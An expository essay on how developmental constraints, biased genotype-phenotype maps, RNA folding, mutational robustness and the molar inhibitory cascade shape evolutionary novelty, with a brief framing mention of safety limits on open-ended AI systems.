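# How Constraints Shaped Novelty in Biological Evolution, and What That Implies for Limits on Open-Ended AI

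## What constraint and novelty mean in evolutionary biology

In evolutionary biology, a constraint is anything that makes some variants or evolutionary paths impossible, rarer or more harmful to survival or reproduction than others. Gravity constrains the size of animals, as do food shortages, skeletons inherited from distant ancestors, and the way embryos grow. Since the late 1970s, biologists have disagreed about how much these factors matter compared with natural selection, and whether constraints only hold evolution back or also contribute to the new forms it produces. Biologists disagree partly because they have used "constraint" and "novelty" to mean different things.

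### Where variants come from

New variants begin with mutation, a random change in an organism's genes. The change spreads by natural selection if its carriers survive and reproduce better than others. It can also spread or vanish by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. Selection and drift affect whether a change spreads, but limbs and leaves form during development, the growth of a many-celled organism, usually from a single cell, to its adult form.

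A mutation can affect the length of a leg only indirectly, by altering how some cells divide, contract, stick together or signal to their neighbours. Depending on what else those cells do, the leg may come out longer, crooked or unchanged. The genotype–phenotype map is the rule that assigns to each set of genes the organism or trait it produces, and it is far from one-to-one. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* (Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, 2024) mentions sea squirts whose embryos develop in much the same way despite very different genomes, and cichlid fishes with almost identical genomes and very different bodies.

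Evolution has two parts, which *The logic of monsters* (Cao, Garai and colleagues, 2024) calls generating and sorting. Mutation and development generate variants, and selection and drift sort them. Selection can sort only the variants that exist. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* (Salazar-Ciudad, 2021) gives the example of an animal that would do best with limbs both very long and very thin, but whose species cannot grow limbs with that combination. The population will evolve limbs that are long but not so thin, or thin but not so long. It will miss the best design however strong the selection, because no individual varies in that direction.

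Biologists picture which forms exist and which don't with a morphospace, a space whose axes are measurements of form. Each organism is a point, and unused forms show up as gaps. Ramsey and Villegas (2024), in *Developmental Channeling and Evolutionary Dappling*, compare it to the set of all arrangements of pieces on a chessboard. White has 20 legal first moves, but would have 512 if any white piece could go to any empty square. Legal positions remain far fewer than conceivable ones as the game goes on. Similarly, vertebrates have four limbs, two or none, and no known vertebrate species, living or extinct, normally has three or five.

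A gap alone is not enough to identify its cause. Five-limbed animals may have appeared and died out, or no embryo may ever have developed five limbs. In 1982 the evolutionary biologist Pere Alberch proposed a thought experiment to distinguish these explanations: let a species breed for many generations with as little selection and as much mutation as possible. The descendants should fill the gaps if selection had caused them, but most gaps should remain if development had. But Cao and colleagues point out that selection also works inside the egg and the womb, where embryos whose parts fail to fit together die whatever the environment, and some would die too early for anyone to notice.

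### The 1985 definition

*Developmental constraints and evolution* (1985), by John Maynard Smith, Alberch and seven others, is the source of the definition most biologists still start from. By its definition, a developmental constraint is a bias in which variant phenotypes arise, or a limit on how much phenotypes can vary, that results from the make-up or dynamics of the developmental system. (A phenotype is an organism's observable form or behaviour.) This covers both forms that development cannot produce and forms it rarely produces. Some later writers reserve "constraint" for the impossible forms and use "developmental bias" for the tendency of a growing organism to turn random mutations into some forms more often than others.

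Maynard Smith and his colleagues also distinguished universal from local constraints, and *On the Evolutionary Significance of Developmental Constraints* (Menser, 2003) discusses their examples. Universal constraints follow from physics and the properties of materials. By the law of the lever, a skeletal change that lets a limb move faster also reduces the force it can exert, unless another change compensates. The same law applies to a crowbar. Local constraints apply to particular groups of organisms. Palms, for example, lack the secondary thickening that allows other trees to taper and branch, so their trunks are mostly straight columns.

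Some palms do branch, though. The 1985 paper argues that a constraint is still a constraint if a lineage can break it, because it changes the odds of the lineage taking one path rather than another. The paper also separates how widely a constraint applies from how hard it is to break. For example, all known species build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, yet no law of physics seems to require it. But if a breakable tendency counts as a constraint, showing that one exists establishes little about how much it mattered. Menser suspects that people who agree on almost nothing else can all adopt the 1985 definition because it is so flexible. The paper itself advises "extreme caution" before attributing an evolutionary trend to such constraints.

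Pleiotropy and modularity do much to determine how strongly a local constraint limits change. Pleiotropy, the effect of one gene on several traits, strengthens the constraint. Galis (2018), in *Development and evolutionary constraints in animals*, argues that mutations disturbing the most interconnected processes in an embryo almost always do harm elsewhere in the body, so selection removes them after they arise and the body plan stays the same. Modularity, the organisation of an organism into parts that are tightly linked within and loosely linked between, weakens the constraint by allowing one part to change without the others. Ramsey and Villegas note that this relief is only partial, since the links inside each part remain.

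### What a constraint constrains

The word "constraint" sounds negative for a historical reason. Biologists had pictured selection as a force driving populations up the slopes of a fitness landscape. The abstract *Why are developmental constraints constraints* explains that the simplest way to fit development into that picture was to treat it as a force opposing selection.

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wanted constraint to have a second, positive meaning. In a passage from *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002), quoted in *Biological constraints as norms in evolution* (Tahar 2022), he asked biologists to count constraints as "directing causes" of particular changes as well as obstacles to changes that selection would otherwise favour. For example, the soft gaps between the bones of a baby's skull come from the way the vertebrate skeleton develops, and they only later became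 useful in mammals, by letting the head deform during birth. This usage fits Gould's definition of a constraint as anything that causes or restricts change without being one of the causes in a favoured theory, which for him was natural selection.

The skull is a "positive" constraint only in the sense that an inherited structure gave direction to later evolution. The example is not evidence that mammals with a different skull would have found fewer or worse solutions to the problem of birth.

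In *Two Concepts of Constraint* (1994), the philosopher Ron Amundson drew a different distinction, based on what a constraint limits. For biologists who study adaptation, a constraint limits adaptation. They calculate the best available behaviour or design, and where the animal falls short of it, they look for the reason. For example, a bird that feeds at a poor source beside a rich one may be unable to see the difference. For biologists who study development, a constraint limits the forms an embryo can generate, whether or not the missing forms would have been useful.

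Leaf arrangement shows how different the answers can be. On many stems the leaves grow in a spiral, which botanists describe with a fraction. For example, 3/5 means that the spiral makes three full turns and passes five leaves before one leaf sits exactly above another. The two numbers are neighbours in the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8...), in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. Sunflower heads reach 89/144. Three-fifths of a circle is 216 degrees, or 144 degrees measured the other way round, and fractions with larger numbers approach an angle of about 137.5 degrees. Chauncey Wright, an early American supporter of Darwin, proposed that plants use this angle because no leaf would then exactly shade another. But the fractions with small numbers are the most common, although they allow plenty of overlap, and infinitely many other angles would avoid overlap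 equally well.

In 1977 G. J. Mitchison proposed an explanation of Fibonacci spirals in plants that doesn't depend on their usefulness. If existing leaves and the tip of the shoot give off an inhibitor, and a new leaf forms at the first spot where the inhibitor drops below a threshold, the geometry produces these spirals. In 1988 K. Niklas simulated how much light different spirals catch. The amounts differ, but a plant can make up the loss by spacing or tilting its leaves differently, and Niklas concluded that the spiral is not strictly a developmental constraint. Amundson replies that Niklas tested only for a limit on adaptation, whereas the spiral is a strict limit on form, which need not make the plant any less well adapted.

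A limit on form is also a limit on adaptation only if selection would have favoured the missing form, which depends on the environment. This often cannot be tested. For example, four-limbed vertebrates have a single bone in the upper arm and in the thigh. Amundson sees little prospect of finding out whether two would have served them better, because there are no animals with two to study.

### A bias away from what?

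Salazar-Ciudad objects to the concept of bias underlying the 1985 definition. In statistics, a bias is a systematic difference between observed and expected values. A developmental bias therefore requires an expected distribution of forms from which development departs. The only candidate he can find is variation equally likely in every direction, which natural selection would need if it alone were to determine where evolution goes. He observes that nobody has ever proposed how an embryo could produce such variation.

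He makes the point with a simulated sheet of cells. Cells along one edge release a signal that fades with distance, and the other cells contract on one side in proportion to the signal they receive, so the sheet curls, most sharply near the edge. Mutations that strengthen or weaken the steps of this process can change only how much the sheet curls overall and how quickly the curl fades away from the edge. A sheet that also curls more sharply farther in requires a rewired network, which takes several rare mutations together. Removing the cell interactions would leave a flat sheet, not allow a wider range of shapes. Cao and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask what evidence could show how limbs would develop without the mechanisms that make limbs.

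Defenders of selection can answer that most traits respond when breeders select on them, so variation seems plentiful. Salazar-Ciudad replies that even if each trait responds on its own, selection may not be able to produce every combination of traits. The few studies that measured many traits together found variation in many directions, but not all. Instead of "bias", he prefers the term "variational properties", meaning the set of forms that a given way of developing produces when mutations change the strength of its interactions or when the environment changes.

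The objection succeeds against any claim about development as a whole, but some comparisons are still possible. Researchers can compare two real ways of developing without treating either as neutral. They can also use an even spread as a standard for comparison, just as one can compare a loaded die with a fair one, as long as they don't assume that embryos would produce that spread if left alone. Constraints outside development often have an obvious baseline. For example, an experimenter can learn what scarcity does to a population by giving it more food.

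Biologists also study which forms arise easily under the name evolvability, the capacity of a population or lineage to produce heritable variation that selection can use. Brigandt, in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, regards evolvability and developmental constraint as two aspects of one phenomenon, since explaining which variants are likely also explains which are unlikely. Salazar-Ciudad is more critical of the term because which variation is useful depends on the environment. In his view, it mixes up the production of variation with its usefulness, which biologists should study one after the other.

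### Novelty and innovation

A novelty is a new kind of part or trait, rather than a change in the size or shape of an old one. An innovation is a novelty that becomes ecologically important, for instance by making a new way of life possible.

Peterson and Müller (2016), in *Phenotypic Novelty in EvoDevo*, reserve "novelty" for a switch from absent to present and treat a change in the length of a bone as continuous variation. By the same reasoning, a bird lineage whose beaks grow longer over many generations has not produced a novelty. The change may matter enormously to the bird, since the shape of a beak affects which foods it can handle. It is still not an innovation, because an innovation requires novelty as well as ecological importance.

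The feather qualifies as a novelty. Peterson and Müller list it among new structural elements because growth switched from flat scales to tubes. It was a novelty when it first appeared, whatever its use, and became an innovation when it changed how the animals that had it lived, most clearly through flight. The two events could be far apart in time. Peterson and Müller point out that selection cannot refine a structure before it exists.

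Peterson and Müller also count as novel an old part that has begun to vary in a way that its ancestors could not, such as the narwhal's tusk, a canine tooth that grows straight by spiralling. They concede that it can be hard to show that this variation was impossible before. They also include the extra toes of Maine Coon cats, which an earlier definition excluded because they repeat an existing part. Any count of novelties therefore depends on how such cases are classified. Peterson and Müller use "innovation" to mean the process that produces a novelty, without reference to ecology.

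### Three claims about constraint and novelty

The claim that evolution was creative under constraint can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The compatibility claim is that novelty continued to arise while the constraint was present. Ramsey and Villegas describe how wings evolved three times, in pterosaurs, birds and bats, from the forelimbs of animals with the same four-limbed plan. Pterosaurs flew on one greatly lengthened finger, birds fly on a whole arm, and bats fly on a spread hand. Supporting the claim only requires evidence that the constraint was in force when the novelty arose. That evidence involves no comparison with an unconstrained lineage, so it doesn't show how much novelty the constraint prevented. Whether a wing counts as new also depends on the unit considered, because the flying organ is new but the bones inside it are old. Ramsey and Villegas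 stress that evolution has reshaped limb bones far more readily than it has made structures with no counterpart in other vertebrates.

The steering claim is that the constraint helped determine which novelties arose. Toe loss in amphibians shows the kind of evidence this claim requires, although losing a toe is not itself a novelty. Frogs that lose toes in evolution tend to lose the first, while salamanders tend to lose the last, and Alberch and a colleague reproduced this difference by reducing cell numbers in embryonic limbs. To test the claim, biologists can compare lineages that develop differently but face similar selection, or compare the forms one lineage's embryos readily produce with the forms that later evolved. A match suggests steering, but they must still rule out that selection happened to favour the same forms.

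The enabling claim is the strongest, that a constraint led to more or better novelty than there would have been without it. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (Ord, 2026) describes a possible example. Female swordtail fish prefer large males, but physiology limits how large a male can grow. Males have instead evolved a long extension of the tail fin that makes them look bigger. Female sailfin mollies have the same preference, and the males have evolved an enlarged fin on the back. Ord argues that the limit on body size prompted these ornaments.

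Perhaps the limit on male size did lead to swords, but testing this would require comparing these fish with the same fish freed from that limit, over the same number of generations, and nobody has such a population. Males able to grow large might have evolved swords as well. The case is better evidence that a constraint can steer evolution by closing one route, so that it takes others. Salazar-Ciudad's objection also applies here, because no one can compare a lineage with development to a lineage without it. A fair test has to loosen one constraint, hold the rest fixed, and define in advance what counts as a novelty and what makes one novelty better than another.

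Researchers now ask the same question about open-ended AI systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Some researchers want to limit these systems for safety, and they need to know whether the systems would still produce novelty under those limits, produce a different kind, or even produce more.

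## How random mutations become non-random variation

Mutations are random in the sense that they occur independently of the forms they produce. Some forms can still arise much more often than others, because thousands of genotypes may produce one form while only a handful produce another. Researchers can calculate this effect exactly for small invented maps from genotype to form and for the folding of short molecules, and they have begun to measure it in the laboratory.

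### A map with sixteen genotypes

In a hypothetical beetle, four genes determine the wing pattern, and each is either off (0) or on (1). Gene 1 makes a dark pigment. Gene 2 gathers the pigment into stripes. Genes 3 and 4 break the stripes into spots, but only if both are on. That gives sixteen genotypes and four patterns.

| Pattern | Genotypes | Share of genotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0011, 0100, 0101, 0110, 0111 | 8/16 |
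| Dark | 1000, 1001, 1010, 1011 | 4/16 |
| Striped | 1100, 1101, 1110 | 3/16 |
| Spotted | 1111 | 1/16 |

Half the genotypes are plain because the other three genes have no effect without pigment. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) call the share in the last column a phenotype's frequency. They distinguish it from the chance that a single mutation turns one phenotype into another, averaged over all the genotypes that produce the first.

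Suppose each mutation flips one gene, and all four genes are equally likely to mutate. The eight plain genotypes have 32 possible mutations between them. Twenty-four of these flip gene 2, 3 or 4 and leave the beetle plain. The other eight switch on the pigment, and the resulting pattern depends on the state of the other three genes. Four of these mutations give a dark beetle, three a striped one and one a spotted one. Repeating this count for the other patterns completes the map.

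| Before the mutation | Plain after | Dark after | Striped after | Spotted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24/32 | 4/32 | 3/32 | 1/32 |
| Dark | 4/16 | 8/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| Striped | 3/12 | 3/12 | 4/12 | 2/12 |
| Spotted | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 0/4 |

No pattern has any advantage here, yet plain beetles spread evenly over their eight genotypes will produce dark, striped and spotted mutants in the ratio 4:3:1, which is also the ratio of those patterns' frequencies in the whole map. Schaper and Louis found the same rough proportionality in much larger maps. It can fail locally, however. Striped beetles produce spotted mutants one time in six, although only one genotype in sixteen is spotted, because two of the three striped genotypes are one mutation away from the spotted one.

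### The folding of RNA

RNA is a chain molecule built from four chemical letters. Some RNAs carry genetic messages, while others, called non-coding RNAs, act directly, for example by speeding up chemical reactions. The chain folds because certain letters pair with others, and the pattern of pairs (the secondary structure, or "shape" below) strongly affects what the molecule can do. Computer programs can predict the shape of short chains fairly accurately from their sequence. Biologists can therefore treat the sequence as a genotype and the shape as a phenotype, and calculate the map between them.

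In *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015) began with all of the roughly one trillion sequences of 20 letters. The sequences that fold form only 11,218 shapes. Just 5% of the shapes account for 58% of the sequences, and the most common shapes have billions of times as many sequences as the rarest.

The figures for longer chains are estimates from samples. At 55 letters there are about 4 trillion possible shapes, and about 0.1% of them account for roughly three-quarters of the sequences. At 126 letters the corresponding share is two in a million. But the number of shapes in this favoured group grows with chain length, from about 4 billion at 55 letters to about 10²⁴ at 126. A strong bias can exclude nearly all possible shapes and still leave more than evolution could ever produce.

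Dingle and colleagues then compared natural RNAs from a database of functional non-coding molecules with two kinds of random sample: sequences drawn at random and then folded, and shapes drawn at random, with every possible shape equally likely. The natural RNAs closely resembled the random sequences and differed greatly from the random shapes. By the fitted formulas, a random 55-letter sequence has on average about four stems (stretches of paired letters), while a random shape of that length has about nine. The 214 natural structures that experimenters had determined directly also matched the random sequences, so the match is not just a product of the folding program.

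This is surprising because natural selection has acted on these molecules. Dingle and colleagues suggest that good-enough shapes are common among the easily found ones, and that selection then works on the particular letters within the shape. They think it unlikely that the shape makes no difference to the organism, because the match persisted when they kept only RNAs whose shape is known to matter. The hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA that cuts itself, fits their explanation. It occurs in all three domains of life, it emerged repeatedly when experimenters selected random RNAs for self-cutting, and its shape is about as common as that of a typical random sequence.

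These results support the steering claim better than most evidence from animals does, because researchers can list or estimate all the possible RNA shapes. This gives them the baseline that Salazar-Ciudad finds missing for embryos.

*Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* contrasts the bias in RNA shapes with the five digits of four-limbed vertebrates. Five probably reflects a developmental pathway that became fixed long ago, so a different number might become standard if evolution started again. The bias in RNA comes from the physics of folding and should produce the same spectrum of shapes every time. This bias also helps adaptation only if the favoured shapes have advantages. They have fewer stems and tolerate more mutations, which may be useful, but this finding is weaker than the match between the bias and the shapes found in nature.

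A real RNA molecule can also switch between several folds. The 2026 paper *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* allows one genotype to have several phenotypes. The bias remains in RNA and in simple models of protein folding and self-assembly.

### Why simple forms are common

Half of all genotypes produce a plain beetle, because it needs only one gene in a particular state. A spotted beetle needs four genes in particular states, so only one genotype in sixteen produces it. Forms that take less information to specify leave more of the genotype free to vary, so more genotypes produce them.

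In 2018 Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis derived a formula for this. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, applied it to biology:

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

P(p) is the probability that a randomly chosen genotype produces phenotype p. K(p) is an estimate of p's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of p. No method can compute this length in general, so researchers estimate it, for example by measuring how far a compression program can shrink the description. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the phenotype. The constant a sets how steeply the upper limit on probability falls as complexity rises, and b raises or lowers the limit for all phenotypes. In Johnston and colleagues' illustration, a = 0.75 and b = 0, so a phenotype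 of complexity 2 can take up at most about 35% of genotypes, and one of complexity 10 at most about 0.6%.

The reasoning behind the formula resembles the thought experiment about monkeys at typewriters. A monkey typing a thousand-character string of 0101... must hit a thousand correct keys. If a computer runs its typing as a program, 21 correct characters are enough to produce the same string. On this view, the genotype is the program and development runs it. The formula applies only if genotypes far outnumber phenotypes and the rules mapping one to the other stay simple as the system grows. It gives only an upper limit on a phenotype's probability, so a simple phenotype may still be rare, although most randomly drawn genotypes produce phenotypes with probabilities close to their limit.

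Johnston and colleagues tested the idea on protein complexes, which are clusters of proteins that bind together. They measured complexity by the number of different kinds of contact surface a cluster needs. Among more than 34,000 known complexes, the most common arrangements needed few kinds. Known six-unit complexes were also far more symmetric than the full set of possible ones.

Selection might favour symmetry itself, so the researchers also simulated square tiles that stick together along matching edges. Populations evolved to make shapes of exactly 16 tiles. Of some 13 million possible shapes, the 17 most symmetric made up about 30% of the outcomes. Selection for symmetry cannot explain that result, because every 16-tile shape was equally fit. The protein data are less decisive. Their complexity curve closely resembles the one for tiles, but the researchers acknowledge that such a close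 match is probably partly luck.

For RNAs of 30 letters, the frequency of a shape among random sequences predicted its frequency in the natural database with a correlation of 0.71. For 100-letter RNAs, sorted into much broader classes, the correlation was 0.92. The last test used an established mathematical model of the yeast cell cycle. Johnston and colleagues varied its 156 chemical parameters at random and recorded how the concentration of one key complex rose and fell. Simple curves were by far the most common, and the curve of normal yeast was both the simplest and the most frequent. But changing parameters in a model is only a proxy for mutating genes, and many of the simulated cells might not have been able to divide.

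The formula has also held up on deep neural networks, but how widely it applies in biology is uncertain. Johnston and colleagues accept that traits affected by many genes may vary almost evenly in all directions. Applying the formula to whole bodies is a further extrapolation. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias toward simple forms in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from a few "genes", but says that clear evidence from real development will be harder to get. A 2025 extension, *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, sets an upper limit on the chance of a mutation from one phenotype to another, based on how much extra information is needed to describe the second once the first is given. This better matches evolving populations, which never start from a random genotype.

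### How robustness can help a population find new forms

The only new pattern a single mutation can give a plain beetle with genotype 0000 is dark. But its descendants can switch on genes 2, 3 and 4 one at a time while staying plain, and from 0111 one more mutation can produce spots. Genotypes that share a phenotype and are linked by single mutations form a neutral network. A population can drift across this network without any visible change, and as it moves, different new forms become reachable by a single mutation.

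Robustness, the share of mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged, therefore reduces the number of new forms that appear immediately but lets the population drift through more genotypes. In *Robustness and evolvability*, Wagner (2008) measured robustness both for individual RNA sequences and for the shapes they fold into. Among 75,000 sequences of 30 letters, more robust sequences had fewer new shapes one mutation away. But when he averaged over all the sequences that fold into the same shape, more robust shapes had more new shapes around their networks of sequences. This is mainly because robust shapes have vastly larger networks, and sequences in different parts of a network mostly have different neighbours.

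That reversal comes partly from how Wagner estimated the variety around a network. He multiplied the count from a small sample by the frequency of the shape, and frequent shapes are the robust ones. His simulated populations are better evidence. He let populations of 500 sequences mutate for ten generations and discarded any sequence that lost the original shape. Populations with a common, robust shape ended with an average of 2,118 different new shapes one mutation away, compared with 874 for those with a rare, fragile shape. He discarded fewer of the robust sequences in each generation, so the survivors were more varied.

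Having more shapes nearby does not necessarily make a useful one easier to find. Wagner also started random walks from many sequences and counted the steps they needed to reach a particular target shape. The robustness of the starting point made almost no difference. The walks passed through a median of 63 other shapes on the way, so the properties of the starting shape soon stopped mattering. The target shape's frequency had a somewhat larger effect.

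Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, worked out when robustness speeds adaptation and when it slows it. In their model, a fixed share of mutations is neutral, and each genotype can mutate to only some of the possible phenotypes. The environment then changes so that one phenotype becomes the fittest, and they calculate how long it takes to appear. If every genotype could reach every phenotype, drift would not give the population access to any new ones, and robustness would always slow adaptation. When each genotype can reach only a few, populations with intermediate robustness adapt fastest. If robustness is too low, most mutants die and the population stays uniform, so perhaps no individual is one mutation away from the fittest phenotype. If it is too high, individuals that are one mutation away rarely produce that phenotype.

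Draghi and colleagues estimate that a typical RNA sequence of 40 letters can reach about 19 shapes out of more than 60,000, so RNA easily meets the condition. The advantage in speed shrinks as populations grow larger or mutate faster. It would disappear if neighbouring genotypes on a network could all reach the same forms, but in RNA a neutral mutation replaces about 30% of the shapes a sequence can reach.

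The model provides a test of the enabling claim, which the previous examples could not. Robustness is a constraint in the broad sense because it makes new variants rarer, and the model varies it while holding the population and the mutation rate fixed. Populations adapt faster with moderate robustness than with none. In a separate calculation, moderate robustness also produces a greater variety of mutant forms. The claim holds under these conditions, if "novelty" means only a different phenotype. Part of the benefit comes from protecting individuals that mutations would otherwise kill or harm.

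Experiments also support the idea that robustness to mutation can help populations adapt. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment on bacteria carrying a gene for a yellow fluorescent protein. Some populations first accumulated mutations that did not affect the protein's function. When the experimenters then selected for green fluorescence, these populations evolved it faster than populations without such mutations, reached higher fitness, and evolved more varied genetic solutions. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* (Elena and Sanjuán, 2008) reports that robustness also aided long-term adaptation in simulated organisms, at least in simple environments.

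### When the fittest form never appears

Schaper and Louis also calculated how long a population typically waits for a particular form to arise. For a population spread over many genotypes, the median waiting time in generations is

T = ln 2 / (N L μ φ)

where N is the number of individuals, L the number of letters in the genome, μ the chance that any one letter mutates, and φ the chance that a mutation produces the form in question. In a population of nearly identical individuals the other terms change, but the wait is still inversely proportional to φ. Plain beetles, if they are spread evenly over their network, will wait four times as long for spots as for a dark wing.

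In RNA, mutation produces some shapes far more often than others. Schaper and Louis simulated a population of 20-letter RNA sequences that drifted while keeping one common shape. Mutations in the sequences that fold into that shape could produce 8,639 other shapes. The most common of these appeared within about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% had never appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take over ten trillion generations.

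They then set up a population of 1,000 that could evolve either of two better shapes, one of which arose about 45 times as often as the other. The common shape usually took over, even when the rare one was much fitter. They call this the "arrival of the frequent", a play on the botanist Hugo de Vries's old complaint that natural selection explains the survival of the fittest but not their arrival.

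The effect depends on the set-up. No single mutation linked the two better shapes, so a population that had settled on the common one could not easily switch to the other. At high mutation rates both shapes appeared regularly, so fitness differences had more influence on the outcome. *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation* found that new forms may come in clusters even at a given average rate. A population that keeps one genotype for a long time produces the same few neighbours repeatedly, and a form that keeps reappearing has more chances to spread.

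The frequency of the fittest form also affects whether a population can reach it. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* (2026) analyzed ten alternative rules for which RNA letters may pair, and found that under every rule, populations could reach the fittest shape more easily when it was a common one. In some real maps, the fittest form is easier to reach than this suggests. Li and colleagues report a study of more than 260,000 variants of a bacterial enzyme that confers antibiotic resistance. Its fitness landscape had many minor peaks on which a population could get stuck, but many uphill routes still led to the highest peak.

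### Gene networks and unreachable forms

RNA has more sequences than shapes, so some sequences must share a shape. *An End to Endless Forms* (Borenstein and Krakauer, 2008) examined a case with as many genotypes as conceivable phenotypes, where each genotype could in principle have its own. Borenstein and Krakauer modeled genes that switch other genes on and off. Each trait receives a signal of +1 or −1 from every active regulatory gene, with the signs fixed at random, and the trait appears if the signals add up to more than zero. They ran every possible genotype through many such randomly wired networks, without selection.

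With 18 regulatory genes and 18 traits, there are 262,144 genotypes and as many possible combinations of traits. Only about 5% of the combinations ever appeared, whereas about 63% would have appeared if each genotype had been assigned a combination at random. This is because a trait with somewhat more activating than inhibiting signals is on for nearly all genotypes, so a combination that needs several such traits to be off may never occur. The combinations that did appear were clustered, and the most frequent ones resembled each other most.

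Adding regulatory genes increased the number of forms but reduced the share of conceivable forms that were reachable. Feeding the output back through the network fifty times, as happens when regulated genes regulate others in turn, left only about ten forms out of 16,384. When the wiring was sparse, with each regulatory gene affecting only a tenth of the traits, some traits never switched on and just 0.6% of conceivable forms appeared. Among the traits that could still vary, however, this modularity made up to almost 80% of the combinations available, because each gene had more influence on its own traits.

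These forms are unreachable only while the wiring stays the same. In the simulated family tree, descendants gained new regulatory genes with different connections. Forms became more alike within each branch and more different between branches. A lineage may therefore lose access to a region of morphospace that its relatives can still enter, which is a local constraint in the sense of the 1985 paper. The model leaves out cell movement, growth and everything else that happens in an embryo, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how many animal forms are impossible.

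### Maps measured in the laboratory

The evidence from RNA shapes and gene networks comes mostly from calculations. Experimenters can now test whether real maps from genotype to phenotype are biased in the same way by building thousands of variants of a gene and recording what each one does.

Li and colleagues describe a study in which Herrera-Álvarez and others reconstructed ancient transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off by binding to particular stretches of DNA. The team built every combination of changes at the sites that had varied during the proteins' evolution and tested them against a set of DNA targets. Some binding preferences were far more likely to arise than others, and the preferences within reach differed between genotypes. Those that were easy to reach from the ancestors tended to be the ones that later evolved in each lineage, which makes the study close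 to the test needed to show that such biases steer evolution.

Laboratory maps usually record one molecular property in a simplified host such as yeast, and Li and colleagues warn that a variant that works there might fail in the original animal. Using simulated landscapes, Brooks, Desai and Carlson (*Mutation choice biases the structure of empirical fitness landscapes*, 2026) found that testing only the mutations that occurred during successful adaptation makes a landscape look smoother and easier to cross than it is. Their result concerns fitness, not binding preferences, but a map restricted to sites that changed in history may mislead in a similar way.

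Mutation is also biased, since some changes of DNA letter happen more often than others. Li and colleagues report that Deepa Agashe and her team altered this bias in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* by modifying the machinery that copies its DNA. Strains that favoured normally rare kinds of mutation had access to more beneficial mutations, while strains with an exaggerated version of the usual bias had up to ten times fewer. The experiment changed the constraint directly and kept the organism otherwise much the same. Its results count against assuming that an inherited bias is the most useful one. A lineage may already have used up many of the improvements that its usual mutations can supply.

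Nobody has a map this complete for an animal's body. The nearest equivalents are measurements of how new mutations alter a single organ, such as a fly's wing, and experiments that disturb a growing embryo and compare the results with the forms found in related species.

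## Growth rules in teeth, digits and wing spots

For a few organs, biologists understand growth well enough to predict which possible forms should be common, rare or missing. They can compare the predictions with living species and fossils, or try to breed animals with the forms that should be hard to produce. They have done this for mammal molars, frog and salamander toes, and the eyespots of a butterfly. A 2026 study examined a related question in the tails of male roundworms.

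### How one molar limits the next

Most placental mammals have three molars on each side of each jaw, which start to grow one after another from front to back. Kavanagh, Evans and Jernvall, in *Evolution of murine dentitions along the path of least developmental resistance*, reported a rule for the relative sizes of these teeth in the mouse, and they published the full study in 2007. Halliday and Goswami (2013), in *Testing the inhibitory cascade model in Mesozoic and Cenozoic mammaliaforms*, describe how Kavanagh's team grew lower molar buds in culture, where the rear molars developed late. When the team cut the rear buds away from the front ones early on, the rear buds returned to their normal rate of growth, so the front molar had evidently been slowing their growth.

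Kavanagh and colleagues named this mechanism the inhibitory cascade. Each growing molar inhibits the one behind it, while the surrounding tissue supplies an activator that promotes growth. If the first molar has size 1, the model gives the size of the molar at position x as

size = 1 + ((a − i)/i)(x − 1)

where a is the strength of activation and i the strength of inhibition. Size here means the area of the chewing surface. Each molar differs from the one in front of it by the same amount, so the three sizes are 1, a/i and 2a/i − 1, as *Variation in Molar Size and Proportions in the Hominid Lineage* sets out.

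| a/i | First molar | Second molar | Third molar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

When the ratio a/i is 0.5, the third molar never forms. At 0.8 the molars get smaller towards the back of the jaw, and at 1.2 they get larger. The three sizes always add up to 3a/i, so the second molar makes up exactly a third of the total.

Two numbers, the sizes of the second and third molars relative to the first, describe the proportions of any row of three molars. The cascade has only one number to vary, so on a graph of those two sizes, the rows it permits all fall on one straight line, where the third molar's relative size is twice the second's minus one. A row with sizes 1, 1.2 and 0.9 is off the line, as is any other row whose middle molar is the largest or the smallest.

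### How well the rule predicts other mammals

Kavanagh and colleagues found that the rule predicted the range of molar proportions among murine rodents (Old World rats and mice) with different diets. Halliday and Goswami then tested it on 132 genera of living and extinct mammals, the oldest from the Jurassic. In 86 genera (65%), the molars became steadily larger or smaller from front to back. The second molar was the largest in 39 genera and the smallest in 7.

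Whether 65% is a good score depends on how many genera would pass without the rule. If all six size orders of three teeth were equally likely, a third would pass. But neighbouring teeth tend to resemble each other, and if each molar were randomly a little larger or smaller than the one in front, half would pass. Related genera also inherit similar teeth from their common ancestors, so the 132 genera are not independent tests.

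The data fit the general pattern better than the exact line. Across the whole sample, the second molar took up 34.6% of the total area, slightly but reliably more than a third. The slope of the line relating the third molar to the second was 2.3, where the model predicts 2. Halliday and Goswami cite slopes much further from 2 in some groups, including 1.39 for voles and their relatives and 0.45 for the dog family. In dogs, the third molar therefore changes less than half as much as the second, rather than twice as much, possibly because their first molar is a specialised slicing tooth.

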